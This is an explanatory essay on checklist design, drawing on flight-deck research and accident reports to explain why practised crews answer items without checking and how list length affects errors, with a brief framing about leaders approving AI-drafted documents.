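# Checklist design, from the flight deck to a leader's approval of AI drafts

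## What is a flight-deck checklist meant to do?

A checklist is a written list of items that people go through one at a time to make sure they have not missed anything important. Ships' crews, nuclear plant operators and surgical teams all use checklists, and their industries have traditionally looked to aviation for guidance on them, as Degani and Wiener noted in *Cockpit Checklists* (1993). US aviation rules require every airline to give its pilots an approved check procedure for each type of aircraft. The procedure must include every safety check needed before starting the engines, taking off or landing, and it must be designed so that pilots do not have to rely on memory.

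Pilots run the normal checklist on every flight, usually from a printed card. For malfunctions and emergencies, they also carry a thick handbook of step-by-step checklists, which they seldom need. Ask the Pilot's *Checked, Set, Roger* (2015), written by a working airline pilot, describes a normal checklist card with up to a dozen short lists, one for each phase from preflight to shutdown. Most lists have five or ten items and take a few seconds, but the preflight list can have thirty or more. Pilots on short routes may go through their checklists three to ten times a day, according to Degani and Wiener's *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (1990). Pilots know that mishandling an emergency checklist can turn a fault into an accident, but Degani and Wiener were less sure that pilots take the normal checklist as seriously.

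In 1990, Degani and Wiener listed eight objectives for a flight-deck checklist, starting with the obvious one of jogging the pilots' memory. Their 1993 list had six objectives and left out the memory aid. Its first objective was to provide a standard basis for verifying the aircraft's configuration (the positions of its flaps, wheels, switches and so on) that should work even when the pilots are not at their best. The other five were to give the pilots a sequence to follow, let them cross-check each other, divide the duties between them, keep everyone informed, and give managers and regulators a means of quality control.

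### One item, from the lever to the answer

Verification comes first on that list because the pilots have normally done the work before anyone reads the checklist. They do it in a flow, a fixed sequence in which a pilot sets the controls from memory, panel by panel. Ask the Pilot describes the first officer's flow after engine start on an aircraft its author flew. The first officer began at the overhead panel and worked from right to left, reconfiguring the air system, turning on the engine anti-ice if the weather required it, switching on the centre-tank fuel pumps, shutting down the auxiliary power unit, and completing a few more steps. The crew ran the "after start" checklist only after this flow, to confirm that the first officer had done all of it.

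The landing gear check shows how a single checklist item works. During the approach, the crew moves the gear lever down. Later, the pilot who is not flying reads "Landing gear?" from the card, and the other pilot looks and answers, "Down, three green." "Down" is the position of the lever, which shows what the crew asked for. "Three green" refers to the indicator lights, which show that the wheels have come down and locked. A wheel can be stuck even when the lever is down, so checking the lever alone doesn't confirm that the gear is ready for landing.

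In challenge and response, one person reads the item aloud, and another checks it and states its condition. Degani and Wiener thought "challenge-verification-response" a more accurate name. In their account, pilot A reads the item, both pilots verify that the setting is right, and pilot B then states what they have verified. Guidance for crews in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Approach-and-landing Accident Reduction Tool Kit* (2000) is stricter about the order. The answering pilot should speak only after checking, and should call out the actual setting if the required one is impossible. The reader should wait for the answer and cross-check it before moving on.

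Verification is the only one of the three parts that makes no sound. A cockpit microphone picks up the challenge and the response, but pilots can give both without looking at anything in between.

Degani and Wiener's term "challenge-response" combines two choices that a designer can make separately: who speaks, and whether the crew reads the list before or after doing the work. They contrast their method with the do-list, in which a pilot hears an item, carries it out and announces the new setting. Two people can run a do-list aloud, with a challenge and a response for every item, but when they read an item there is no completed work to verify.

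### Two redundancies, and how a crew can lose both

Engineers add redundancy to a machine by giving it a second part that can do the job if the first one fails. Degani and Wiener found two kinds of redundancy in the checklist procedure. Set-up redundancy, which they called "configuration redundancy" in 1990, comes from doing the work from memory and then checking it against the list. Mutual redundancy comes from having two people check each item. A pilot who forgot to lower the gear may discover this when the item comes up. If he sees only what he expects to see, his colleague may still notice that the gear lights are out.

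A checklist adds much protection only if the pilot looks at each item again instead of answering from memory. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pilot's flow misses an item once in 1,000 flights and that the check overlooks a missed item once in 100. The error then survives both steps once in 100,000 flights. This calculation requires the 1 in 100 to be the chance that the check fails when the flow has already failed. If the pilot answers from his memory of the flow and wrongly believes he lowered the gear, he will also say that he lowered it. The check then fails nearly every time the flow has missed an item, and the risk returns to about one in 1,000. A second pilot adds protection only if he also looks for himself.

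*After Landing Checklist*, a page from a US Navy flight manual, specifies when a pilot can report that the landing gear is down. The pilot waits until all three indicators are green and the light in the gear handle is out, then reports "Down and locked". The copilot also verifies the three green lights. For especially important items, airlines may similarly require both pilots to answer aloud, although this doesn't guarantee that both have looked.

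Degani and Wiener saw both protections fail on ordinary airline flights. Some pilots read out the items without looking up from the card, so they never cross-checked their colleague. The flying pilot often gave the correct answer as soon as he heard the challenge, without looking at the control. In *Designing a Better Error Trap*, Berman and Dismukes (2010) describe how natural this feels to a captain. The captain finishes a flow with a quick glance at a panel of six switches and two rotary selectors, hears the challenge "Pressurization?", looks at one of the selectors and replies, "Set."

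This leads to ritual use, in which people give the checklist's answers without making the checks that the answers report. Set-up redundancy is lost because nobody compares the answer with the control, and mutual redundancy is lost because the second person is only listening. From the answers alone, a manager or an investigator can't tell this crew from one that looked.

Ritual use is therefore a different failure from leaving the checklist out, and it is harder to see. An airline pilot writes in Ask the Pilot that in his entire career at major airlines he never saw a crew skip a checklist on purpose. That is compatible with what Degani and Wiener saw, because a crew can run every checklist on every flight and still check very little.

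### Where the research came from

Although checklists are central to flying, they received little study until a run of accidents in the late 1980s. Within 25 months, three US airliners crashed or ran off a runway in accidents for which the federal investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), named misuse of a checklist as one of the probable causes. In August 1987, Northwest Airlines Flight 255 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed, retracted. Its crew was under time pressure and had never run the checklist that began with them. The crash killed 156 people, two of them on the ground, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1988). Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth with the same surfaces retracted, although its crew had given all the correct checklist responses. USAir Flight 5050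 ran off a runway at LaGuardia into the water with its rudder trim wrongly set.

At the public hearing on the Detroit crash, Earl Wiener, a professor of management sciences, testified that he knew of no human-factors research on how to design a checklist and had found nothing on the subject in his library. (Human factors is the study of how people's abilities and limits bear on the design of equipment and procedures.) The NTSB report describes this testimony but doesn't name him. He and Asaf Degani later searched US and Western European databases and also found no such research on the checklists then in use, though a few experimenters had tested computerised ones.

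Regulations required airlines to supply checklists but did not specify how to present them. Degani and Wiener found that the government inspector assigned to each airline approved or rejected its checklists according to the inspector's own philosophy. The board had raised the subject once before, in 1969, after a Pan American Boeing 707 took off without flaps and crashed. It recommended a review of airline checklists to ensure that each one reminded the crew of every critical item immediately before takeoff. Eighteen years later, it asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, for research on whether any way of presenting a checklist makes the people who use it perform better.

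That request called for a comparison, which nobody fully carried out. The FAA's answer was *The Use and Design of Flightcrew Checklists and Manuals* (Turner and Huntley, 1991), which reviewed checklists and manuals from six large airlines and nine smaller carriers, along with accident reports and a pilots' union survey of pilots. It found 21 cases involving a defective or misused checklist in a little under four years of accident records. In five of those, the crew had not used a checklist at all. The report issued design guidelines but also listed questions that still needed research, including whether capital letters are harder to read than mixed case.

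For a study funded by NASA, Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews from the observer's seat on 72 flights at one US airline, about 140 hours of flying. They did not tell the crews exactly what they were looking for, and they took no notes in flight. They also interviewed ten captains and five first officers from seven major airlines. Finally, they searched three databases of accidents and incidents: the safety board's, the International Civil Aviation Organization's, and a NASA system that collects voluntary reports from pilots and controllers of things that went wrong.

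Degani and Wiener wrote that their study was not meant to provide statistical estimates, and they offered the incident stories as illustrations, not as a sample. They considered a statistical analysis of the accident reports but decided against it because most reports described how an accident ended and not what kind of checklist error had contributed to it. The voluntary reports were also limited because people choose what to report. The study is therefore good evidence that pilots do certain things with checklists, such as answering without looking, but it does not show how often. Degani and Wiener also did not test a redesigned checklist by comparing crews who used it with crews who did not. The eleven guidelines at the end of the 1993 paper are expert judgement informed by close observation, and they warned that some of the guidelines conflict.

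Dismukes and Berman (2010) report in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* that many airlines nevertheless changed their checklists to follow the advice. When they began their own observations, they knew of no other direct study of checklist use on real flights published since 1993. Barshi, Degani and two others (2016), writing for NASA, mention one carefully evaluated case in which new cockpit procedures cut pilots' observed errors by 84 per cent. That redesign covered procedures in general, so the figure doesn't show how much a better checklist would achieve by itself.

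### The words that reached everyone else

Most people outside aviation who know these ideas met them through *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009), a popular book by the surgeon Atul Gawande. Gawande became known for a surgical checklist of 19 items that takes about two minutes. According to Boston University's *Medical Advice from Atul Gawande*, the team runs it before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. An early checklist of his own had failed within a day, and he went to Boeing for help from Daniel Boorman, who was in charge of the company's checklists. The terms the book made familiar come largely from that visit.

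Gawande's book distinguishes between do-confirm and read-do checklists. With a do-confirm list, people do their jobs from memory and experience, then stop to confirm that they have done everything. Pilots call this flow-then-check, and it preserves redundancy because the list is a second check on the set-up. With a read-do list, which Degani and Wiener call a do-list, people carry out each item as they read it. Gawande also took from Boorman the pause point, a defined moment at which work stops until the team has run the checklist, and the advice to concentrate on "killer items", the steps that are most dangerous to miss.

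That last phrase is older than the book. Degani and Wiener heard it from pilots and used it narrowly, for an item whose omission can by itself cause an accident. In popular use it now means any step that would be dangerous to miss, which covers many more items. The book is a useful source for this vocabulary, but its practical rules, including its numbers for the length of a list, need separate evidence.

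### The person who signs

Under US rules, the captain and a dispatcher must both sign a release before a flight, and may do so only if both believe the flight can be made safely. The NTSB found that before the Detroit crash, the first officer had signed in the captain's place. Similarly, an approving leader is a person whose signature releases a document, for example an executive sending out a report, an official issuing a decision or a judge signing an order. Such a leader usually did not write the document and cannot check all of it, and an AI system may now have drafted it. This position is harder than the captain's, because no indicator lights show whether a paragraph is correct, and a leader who did none of the work has no earlier set-up to confirm with a checklist. But both face the same temptation to say "checked" because the answer has always been "checked". Which choices in checklist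 design make people look again, and which of them still matter when a leader must approve an AI draft without being able to check it in full?

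## How do practised people come to answer without checking?

On the morning of 31 August 1988, the crew of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 ran their checklists before taking off from Dallas-Fort Worth for Salt Lake City. The second officer read "Flaps", and the first officer answered, "Fifteen, fifteen, green light." This was the correct response for the flap handle, the flap gauge and the light that shows the slats are extended, but the crew had not extended the flaps or the slats. Degani and Wiener quote the investigators' finding, from the cockpit voice recorder, that less than a second passed between the challenge and the answer.

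The Boeing 727 lifted off, could not climb, and hit the ground after about 22 seconds. Fourteen of the 108 people on board died. A horn should have warned the crew that the aircraft was not ready for takeoff, but it never sounded. Mechanics had replaced the horn three weeks earlier, after someone reported it as weak and intermittent. The NTSB later found that a switch elsewhere in the warning system was dirty and out of adjustment. The board voted 4 to 1 to blame the captain, the first officer and the failed warning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989).

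One second is very little time for this check. Dismukes and Berman note that the eyes must rest on something for about 0.3 seconds to take it in properly. Looking at the handle, the gauge and the light would therefore take about 0.9 seconds, plus the time to move the eyes between them. The first officer could have started looking before the challenge or finished while speaking, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the check was skipped. But a proper look at any of the three would have shown that the answer was wrong.

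The NTSB attributed the answer to familiarity. Crews usually set the flaps to 15 for takeoff, and the green light always goes with the slats, so the correct response is nearly always the same. Pilots can easily start giving the response they expect to be true. At the public hearing, the first and second officers both recalled other times when someone had answered a flap challenge based on expectation. The board also found that Delta's checklists and the way its crews ran them did not differ significantly from those at other airlines.

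The board concluded that crews needed more discipline and asked for manuals that state clearly who must look at each item. Dismukes and Berman later argued that telling pilots to follow the procedure has limited effect, because most of them do not notice when they stop checking. If they are right, a checklist designer needs to know why pilots stop.

### What one observer saw on 60 flights

Accident reports cannot show how common this is on flights that end safely. To find out, Berman, an airline pilot, watched 60 ordinary flights from the cockpit's observer seat between 2005 and 2008. Thirty-seven were at one airline, 21 at another and two at a third. He noted every deviation he could see from the airline's written procedures, even if it was trivial or sensible in the circumstances.

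He recorded 899 deviations, or about 15 per flight. Of these, 194 concerned checklists, 391 concerned monitoring (keeping watch on the aircraft and on the other pilot), and 314 concerned operating the aircraft itself. Dismukes and Berman sorted the checklist deviations into six kinds and counted how many were noticed and corrected.

| What the crew did | Times seen | Times trapped |
|---|---|---|
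| Used the list to do the work instead of confirming it | 48 | 1 |
| Answered without looking | 43 | 7 |
| Left an item out, or did it incompletely or wrongly | 42 | 6 |
| Started the list at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
| Ran the list from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Did not start the list | 13 | 10 |
| Total | 194 | 28 |

Only 14 per cent of the checklist deviations were caught, and in more than a third of those, a pilot had forgotten to call for a checklist and the other pilot suggested it. Excluding cases of this kind, 18 out of 181 were caught, or one in ten. A colleague notices a missing checklist far more easily than an answer given without checking.

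Some of these categories are broad. The 43 answers without looking include some where the pilot spoke first and looked afterwards, and some where a pilot reported a wrong setting as correct. The 42 incomplete or faulty items include cases where the pilot merely used the wrong words, such as "set" when the procedure required a number.

Dismukes and Berman estimated that crews' error rate on checklists was "probably well under one percent" per opportunity for error, which is typical of skilled work. One airline's ten checklists for one aircraft type contained 197 challenges and responses, and a pilot could depart from the procedure in several ways at each. Crews averaged 3.2 checklist deviations per flight, which is 1.6 per cent of 197, so the rate falls below one per cent only if each challenge or response counts as at least two opportunities.

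Either way the rate is low, but it mostly describes checks of items that were already correct. Safety depends on how often a check catches an item that is wrong. The study's closest figure for this comes from 62 occasions when a crew failed to set up one of the aircraft's systems properly. Someone corrected the mistake on 32 of them. This figure only partly measures how well checklists work, because some of those systems may not have been on a list and pilots sometimes spotted the mistake just by keeping watch. Still, a crew can perform more than 99 per cent of its checks as written and miss a large share of the items that are wrong.

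Like Degani and Wiener's observations, the study's counts are a weak guide to how often these things happen. Only one observer could go on each flight, so nobody knows whether a second would have counted the same things. Berman judged whether a pilot was looking by the direction of the pilot's head, so he could have wrongly counted a pilot as looking or as not looking. He was sometimes busy taking notes, and he spotted more checklist deviations in the aircraft he knew best. The crews knew he was there, which may have made them more careful than usual.

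Pilots in their first year in a particular seat and aircraft type deviated about as often as the others, though all of them were experienced airline pilots. Crews on late flights did not deviate significantly more than crews on time, so hurry cannot be the whole explanation, though Dismukes and Berman still consider it a cause. About a third of the flights had no checklist deviations, while one had 13. Crews with more checklist deviations before takeoff also tended to have more afterwards (the correlation was 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match), which suggests that some crews had looser habits than others.

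Berman did not ask the pilots why they had deviated, and he could rarely tell a deliberate shortcut from a slip. He and Dismukes drew their explanations from general psychology and called them "somewhat speculative, but arguably plausible". Automaticity has the most direct experimental support of the mechanisms they proposed.

### Automaticity

Automaticity means performing a practised task quickly, with little attention to its content. A pilot who has run the same checklist thousands of times no longer has to think about what comes next. According to Dismukes and Berman, reading every item from the card then feels laborious and slows down a crew that is often in a hurry to leave. Pilots may also see a fast recital as a sign of competence, a misjudgement that Dismukes and Berman think training should correct.

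Nearly all the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said that checklists often turned into an automatic routine, which some called "sing-song". Degani and Wiener compare this to driving along a familiar road and realising that you remember nothing of the last few miles. The comparison makes the checklist sound safer than it is, because the absent-minded driver is still steering by the road, while a pilot can give the familiar answer to a challenge without using any information from the instruments.

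People can give the wrong answer to a checklist item even when they know the right one. In one voluntary report that Degani and Wiener reprint, two pilots worked out that their heavy aircraft needed a flap setting of 5 on a hot day instead of the usual 1, and both acknowledged this. They then set the flaps to 1, marked their airspeed indicators with the speeds for flaps 1, and confirmed flaps 1 on the takeoff checklist. One noticed the mistake halfway through the takeoff run.

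Barshi and Healy (1993), in *Checklist Procedures and the Cost of Automaticity*, tested the effect of routine in three pen-and-paper experiments. People proofread sets of multiplication problems, as a stand-in for running a spoken checklist. The order of the operations was the same in every set in one condition and changed from set to set in another. In the first experiment, Barshi and Healy timed the proofreading to establish that a fixed order encourages automaticity. In the second, they planted errors for people to find, and in the third they added alerts meant to stop the task from becoming automatic.

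People who had a varied order or received alerts found significantly more errors than people who worked through the same order each time. This supports the claim that routine itself makes people miss errors, which observation in a cockpit cannot establish. But checking multiplication is very different from checking an aircraft, and nobody in these experiments had been repeating the same list for years. We can therefore infer the direction of the effect, but little about its size among airline pilots.

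Airlines could not easily vary the order of checklist items. The order usually helps pilots move their hands and eyes across the panels, and Degani and Wiener point out that on a paper card it is the only indication of how far the crew has got. Shuffling the items might make pilots more alert, but it might also make them lose their place. An alert would be easier to add, though a crew that heard the same one on every flight might get used to it too.

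Some pilots have found their own ways to slow down. Berman watched a first officer point to each item on the overhead panel while calling it out, which drew both pilots' attention to the actual switches. Berman and Dismukes recommend the technique because it makes the check slightly slower and more deliberate. They did not compare crews who pointed with crews who did not, so the advice rests on observation and on what psychologists know about practised actions.

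### Seeing the expected setting

Even a pilot who does look can get the answer wrong. On one of the flights Berman observed, the first officer asked about the air supply from the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that provides power and air on the ground. The captain looked at the switch and answered "On", but it was off. Berman and Dismukes think this may have been "looking without seeing", in which a person sees the setting they expect instead of the one in front of them.

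On another flight, a captain answered "Closed" to a challenge about the doors while looking down into a flight bag. A cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the error. A reminder to look at the panel would have helped this captain, but not the one who misread the switch, who was already looking at it.

Degani and Wiener explain that the brain combines what the eyes see with what it remembers, and that with experience the memory can override the new information. Many of the pilots they interviewed had at some time looked at a wrong setting, perceived it as the right one, and answered accordingly. A quick glance makes this more likely, since laboratory research shows that people make more errors when they respond faster.

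A second person does not always help, because both people may expect the same thing. In another voluntary report, a flight engineer answered that a valve between two hydraulic systems was closed when it was open. The captain then told the ground crew that the valve was closed and that one of the systems had no pressure. But that system was pressurising the nose-wheel steering, and the tow bar broke as the aircraft was pushed back from the gate. The pilot who wrote the report could explain the mistake only by supposing that people who check the same valve and gauge before every departure come to expect the usual reading.

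Relying on expectation is especially dangerous when someone else has changed a setting. In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with its cabin pressurisation switched to manual, apparently by maintenance staff. The pilots missed this during their preflight work and two checklists. Pilots normally find that control where they left it, so they had little reason to expect anything else. As the aircraft climbed, they mistook the warning horn for a different alarm and lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. The aircraft flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel, and all 121 people on board died.

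### Remembering an earlier flight

Sometimes a pilot answers from memory because he clearly remembers setting the control, but he may be remembering an earlier occasion. Dismukes and Berman call this source memory confusion. An airline pilot may have set the same switch on the same panel only a few hours before, and on hundreds of flights before that, so the memories are hard to tell apart.

Here the pilot answers from a real memory without checking the panel, which differs from both looking without seeing and guessing carelessly. If the memory is from the morning's flight, the pilot can feel sure and still be wrong.

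Unclear procedures can encourage pilots to answer without checking. Dismukes and Berman found that written instructions often didn't specify whether pilots should look at an item again or could answer from remembering that they had just set it. Pilots can answer some items only from memory, such as whether the ground crew has signalled that its equipment is clear of the aircraft. Berman and Dismukes therefore advise airlines to specify which items require a second look.

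Habits from another aircraft can create the same false belief that a job is done. In 1987, an Air New Orleans commuter aircraft crashed just after takeoff because its crew had not moved the levers controlling engine speed to their takeoff position. The captain had 47 hours on that type and the first officer 15. Both had flown much more on another aircraft, whose crews set these levers before taxiing. On the new one, setting them was the last item before takeoff. Degani and Wiener quote the NTSB's conclusion that under pressure the pilots may have fallen back on the old pattern and believed the levers were already in place.

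There is less evidence for this mechanism than for automaticity. Psychologists have studied how people confuse one memory with another in other settings, but neither the accident investigators nor Berman could see what a pilot was remembering, so they could not tell a false memory from an automatic answer.

### When a skipped check does no harm

People usually correct a bad habit when it causes trouble, but skipping a check hardly ever does. Suppose again, with invented figures, that a pilot's flow misses an item once in 1,000 flights. If the pilot always answers the checklist without looking at that item, the answer will still be right on the other 999. At four flights a day for 200 days a year, the pilot would give a false answer less than once a year, and another safeguard might catch the error before anyone noticed.

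Dismukes and Berman traced the outcomes of 518 deviations of all kinds on 31 of the flights they observed, and 460 had no visible consequence beyond weakening a safeguard. Only one answer given without looking left the aircraft in an undesired state, such as flying at the wrong speed or with a system wrongly set. Pilots feel a bounced landing immediately, but they get no such signal when their checking becomes careless, so it can get worse for years without their knowledge.

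Degani and Wiener make a similar point about seat belts. Drivers know what can happen without one, but most journeys end safely either way, so their own experience gives them little reason to wear it. A checklist can come to seem equally unnecessary when pilots run it day after day and find nothing wrong. Colleagues could correct a pilot who answers without checking, but on the observed flights they seldom did, partly because first officers are slower to correct captains than captains are to correct them.

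Researchers have tried supplying the feedback deliberately. In *A feedback intervention to increase digital and paper checklist performance* (2011), pilots flew a simulator and then received graphs of their checklist accuracy, along with spoken comments. Before the feedback, they completed 38 per cent of items correctly with paper checklists and 39 per cent with digital ones. With feedback, both figures rose to nearly 100 per cent. They stayed there after the researchers stopped giving feedback and praise, and in a later test.

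Rantz and Hilton (2009), in *Comparing the Accuracy of Performing Digital and Paper Checklists*, describe what appears to be the same experiment. The participants were six college students qualified to fly by instruments alone. Pairs of students started receiving feedback at different times. If each pair improves only when its own feedback begins, practice alone is an unlikely explanation. Performance did not fall when the researchers withdrew the feedback, which is encouraging for training but leaves the staggered start as the main evidence that feedback caused the improvement. Accuracy did not differ significantly between paper and digital checklists at a normal workload.

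The improvement was very large, but from an unusually low starting point. Students who get fewer than four items in ten right have probably not yet learned to use a checklist properly, while an airline captain has learned it so well that it has become automatic. The experiment shows that feedback can build a good habit that can last after the feedback stops, but it does not show that feedback can repair a habit that has worn away over a career.

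Giving such feedback at an airline is harder, because somebody has to know whether the pilot really checked. Dismukes and Berman suggest programming simulators with unexpected faults that a careful check would reveal. An instructor could also take one pilot aside and ask for a deliberate mistake, to see whether the other notices. Both methods would make wrong items common enough for pilots to learn from missing them. Dismukes and Berman also propose devices that record how long a pilot's eyes rest on each item. These ideas are reasonable extensions of the theory, but Dismukes and Berman did not test them.

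### Is checklist fatigue something different?

In medicine, people often blame empty ticks on "checklist fatigue". Corbett (2025), in *CORESS Feedback*, describes a typical case from a collection of surgical safety reports. A patient's heart stopped four days after a valve replacement. The resuscitation trolley had no leads to connect a pacemaker, so the staff took considerably longer to restart the patient's circulation. The leads had already been missing that morning, when someone ticked them as present.

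The person who reported the case attributed it to checklist fatigue, which can set in when people repeat a check that usually finds nothing wrong. Staff said the list was long and complicated and the checks were unnecessary. The advisory board agreed, and warned against going through a list without making the checks. It added that staff are more likely to adopt a checklist if they helped design it.

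Datt (2024), in *The checklist checkup & checklist fatigue*, puts more of the blame on excessive detail. Datt is a perfusionist, who runs the machine that takes over from a patient's heart and lungs during surgery, and admits to ticking items without attending to them. Datt blames personal attitude as well as lists padded with items such as restocking the cart. These lapses are especially likely when there is plenty of time, which fits boredom or habit better than overwork.

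These accounts describe a recognisable experience, but neither Corbett nor Datt measured it. Neither compared accuracy on the first and the hundredth use of a list, or between staff with few lists and staff with many. In the case of the missing leads, people gave fatigue as an explanation afterwards. Expectation would explain the false tick equally well, since the leads were usually there. So would the fact that a false tick had no consequence on mornings when nobody needed the leads.

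The term "checklist fatigue" is still useful if it means something narrower than "ticking without looking". Automaticity comes from skill, and it can affect a pilot who believes in the checklist and intends to follow it. Checklist fatigue includes a loss of willingness, as people faced with too many lists, too many items or too much repetition stop believing that the effort is worthwhile. Repetition contributes to both, so one person can have both at once. Researchers could separate them by cutting the number of lists while keeping the remaining one equally familiar. If people then checked more carefully, fatigue would be the better explanation.

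People can also give false answers without either. In another of Corbett's cases, a surgeon removed the wrong patch of skin from a woman's shoulder. The checklist recorded the site as marked, but nobody had marked it. Staff had filled in the form beforehand to save time, on a day when the surgeon was running late and an unfamiliar new briefing had delayed them further.

Impatience with a checklist and automatic recitation need different design remedies. Removing pointless items may win back people who have lost patience, but it will do less for a pilot who recites the list automatically, since a shorter list is also easier to learn by heart.

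## How long can a checklist be?

On some older airliners, pilots had as many as 76 items to check before starting the engines on the first flight of the day, and 37 at later stops. Degani and Wiener thought a single list that long was "somewhat absurd", and reported that many pilots complained that they accidentally skipped items on long lists. But they did not set a maximum length. The length of a checklist depends on what it has to cover, and people in the industry disagreed about that.

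Some argued for what Degani and Wiener call the systems engineering approach, in which a checklist includes nearly everything the pilots have to set. On this view, the list is there to verify that the aircraft is ready, and if it omits a setting, pilots rely on their flow alone to get it right and a mistake can pass unnoticed. Others argued from human performance that the list is a second check, run by people with limited patience, so it should contain only the most important items. A long list doesn't guarantee safety if pilots rush it or stop using it because of its length.

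The two sides disagreed, for example, about whether the checklist should include the pilots' shoulder harnesses. One side considered the harness critical. The other replied that pilots fasten it out of habit and that forgetting it is very unlikely to cause an accident. They could accept the same facts and still disagree, because the first side cared whether the harness had to be fastened, while the second cared whether checking it was worth the crew's attention.

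One airline's Boeing 757 checklist had 50 items for the period from engine start to just before takeoff, while another airline's checklist for the same aircraft had 13. The lengths differed partly because some airlines were less willing to leave checks to the aircraft's monitoring computer. Degani and Wiener doubted that the industry would ever agree on which items were important enough to list.

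Pilots also differed in how long a checklist they would tolerate. One airline's DC-9-50, which flew short and medium routes, had 81 items for engine start, taxi and takeoff, and its pilots worried about poor checklist discipline. Pilots on long routes run their lists only once or twice a day, often before crossing an ocean with few places to land, and those Degani and Wiener interviewed objected less to a long list. The sample was small, but the difference makes sense, since a two-minute list takes up far more of a short-haul crew's day.

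Crews cut corners on both long and short lists. With long ones, Degani and Wiener saw crews do the work while reading the items, which saved time but lost the redundancy of setting up the aircraft first and then checking it. Dismukes and Berman mention a checklist that repeated almost every step of the flow before it, and suggest that pilots found it simpler to skip the flow and use only the list. A shorter list makes skipping the flow less tempting but riskier. At one airline, the flow during descent included turning on the seat-belt sign, checking the pressurisation and scanning the flight instruments for failure warnings. The checklist covered only the first two, so a pilot who skipped the flow would miss the instrument scan.

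A short list is also easy to memorise. Degani watched six Boeing 757 crews, and two of them each flew a leg without running any in-flight checklists or taking the card out of its slot. Both legs were short and came at the end of the day. Degani and Wiener thought this partly explained the lapses, but they also thought the short list tempted pilots to rely on memory.

### Splitting a long list

Degani and Wiener mainly recommended dividing a long list into shorter ones, without necessarily removing any items. An airline can cover the time on the ground with two lists, one before engine start and one before takeoff, or with five: preflight, before start, after start, taxi and before takeoff. Thomassen and colleagues heard similar advice from the experienced checklist users they interviewed for *Implementation of checklists in health care; learning from high-reliability organisations* (2011).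 One pilot's organisation had split its long list of normal procedures into sections to use before takeoff, in flight and before landing.

Within each list, Degani and Wiener recommended grouping the items by aircraft system, such as hydraulics, electrics or pressurisation, and leaving a gap on the card between groups. They based this on a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, who estimated that people can hold about seven items in working memory, give or take two. Miller also found that people can remember several related items as a single "chunk". A pilot who loses the place halfway down a card can more easily remember "we had finished the hydraulics" than "we had finished item 23".

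Splitting a checklist gives a crew more chances to forget a list or start it at a bad time. In Berman's observations, these two mistakes made up 44 of the 194 checklist deviations. Degani and Wiener did not compare split and unsplit lists, so their work doesn't show whether the benefit of splitting outweighs this added risk.

### Do longer lists produce more mistakes?

Dismukes and Berman list the checklist deviations in each phase of flight alongside the number of challenges and responses that one airline's checklists required in that phase. The last column below gives the ratio of the two.

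| Phase | Lists | Challenges and responses | Deviations on 60 flights | Deviations per challenge or response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before taxi | 3 | 80 | 83 | 1.04 |
| Taxi-out | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0.91 |
| Climb | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Descent | 1 | 19 | 33 | 1.74 |
| Approach | 2 | 22 | 30 | 1.36 |
| Taxi-in | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0.27 |
| Parking | 1 | 23 | 11 | 0.48 |

Dismukes and Berman describe the deviations as roughly proportional to the number of items, but that pattern comes mostly from the table's first row, pre-taxi. The correlation between items and deviations is 0.92 across all seven phases and 0.25 without that row. Taxi-out, approach and taxi-in each had 22 challenges and responses, yet crews deviated 20 times during taxi-out, 30 times during approach and only 6 times during taxi-in.

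The three pre-taxi lists averaged about 27 challenges and responses each, more than in any other phase, but their error rate per item was close to the overall average. This is evidence against the idea that long lists make people careless. The highest rates came in descent and approach, when pilots have much else to do. Dismukes and Berman think these competing tasks probably contributed.

However, the comparison is seriously flawed because the item counts come from one aircraft type at one airline, while the deviations come from six types at three airlines. A crew in another aircraft may have had twice or half as many items to check during descent. Berman also recorded three deviations in cruise, where the aircraft in the table has no checklist.

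Of the 194 deviations, 109 also concerned the whole list rather than individual items, for example because the crew ran it from memory or started it late. Each of the 60 flights had 197 challenges and responses, so the other 85 deviations come to a rate of about 0.7 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for all 194. The table therefore can't show whether length makes people check each item less carefully.

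### What a short list gains and loses

Even if people check every item equally well, a longer list gives them more chances to get one wrong. Suppose that each check has a 1.6 per cent chance of being faulty, and that one faulty check doesn't make another more likely. The chance that all *n* checks are sound is then 0.984 to the power *n*. For 7 items this is about 89 per cent, so the crew makes at least one faulty check about 11 per cent of the time. For 30 items, the chance of at least one faulty check rises to about 38 per cent.

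Real faults are less evenly spread than this calculation assumes. The same calculation for 197 challenges and responses predicts at least one deviation on 96 per cent of flights, but Berman saw one or more on only 68 per cent. The 38 per cent figure is therefore probably too high for a typical crew and too low for a careless one.

A bigger problem is that the calculation includes faulty checks but leaves out items that nobody checks. Suppose the aircraft has 30 settings, the pilot sets each one wrong during the flow once in 1,000 flights, and a faulty check always misses the mistake. With all 30 on the list, the crew misses a mistake on about one flight in 2,100 (30 × 0.001 × 0.016). With only 7 on the list, the other 23 have no second check, and the crew misses a mistake on about one flight in 43, nearly 50 times as often.

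Most of those extra mistakes may be harmless. Suppose that only mistakes on the 7 items on the short list can cause an accident. Both lists include those items, so the short list is safer only if crews check them better when the other 23 are gone. If the extra items doubled the failure rate for the critical ones, from 1.6 to 3.2 per cent, the long list would double the risk of an accident.

The dispute therefore depends largely on whether adding minor items makes people worse at checking the important ones. To test this, an experimenter could give some crews a list of 7 critical items and others the same 7 mixed with 23 minor ones, then set one critical item wrongly in a simulator and count how many crews in each group notice. Neither Degani and Wiener nor Dismukes and Berman made this comparison, and Dismukes and Berman wrote that their explanations and remedies still needed to be tested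 in experiments.

In *Is Less More When Using and Creating Checklists?* (2007), Rousey and Sharma of the aerospace company Northrop Grumman compared checklists of different lengths. They asked 20 people to look for usability problems on two websites. The participants were comfortable with computers but had never evaluated a web page. Each person used two of four checklists, which ranged from 25 to 300 items. People with the shorter lists missed problems, while people with the longer lists gave up before the end.

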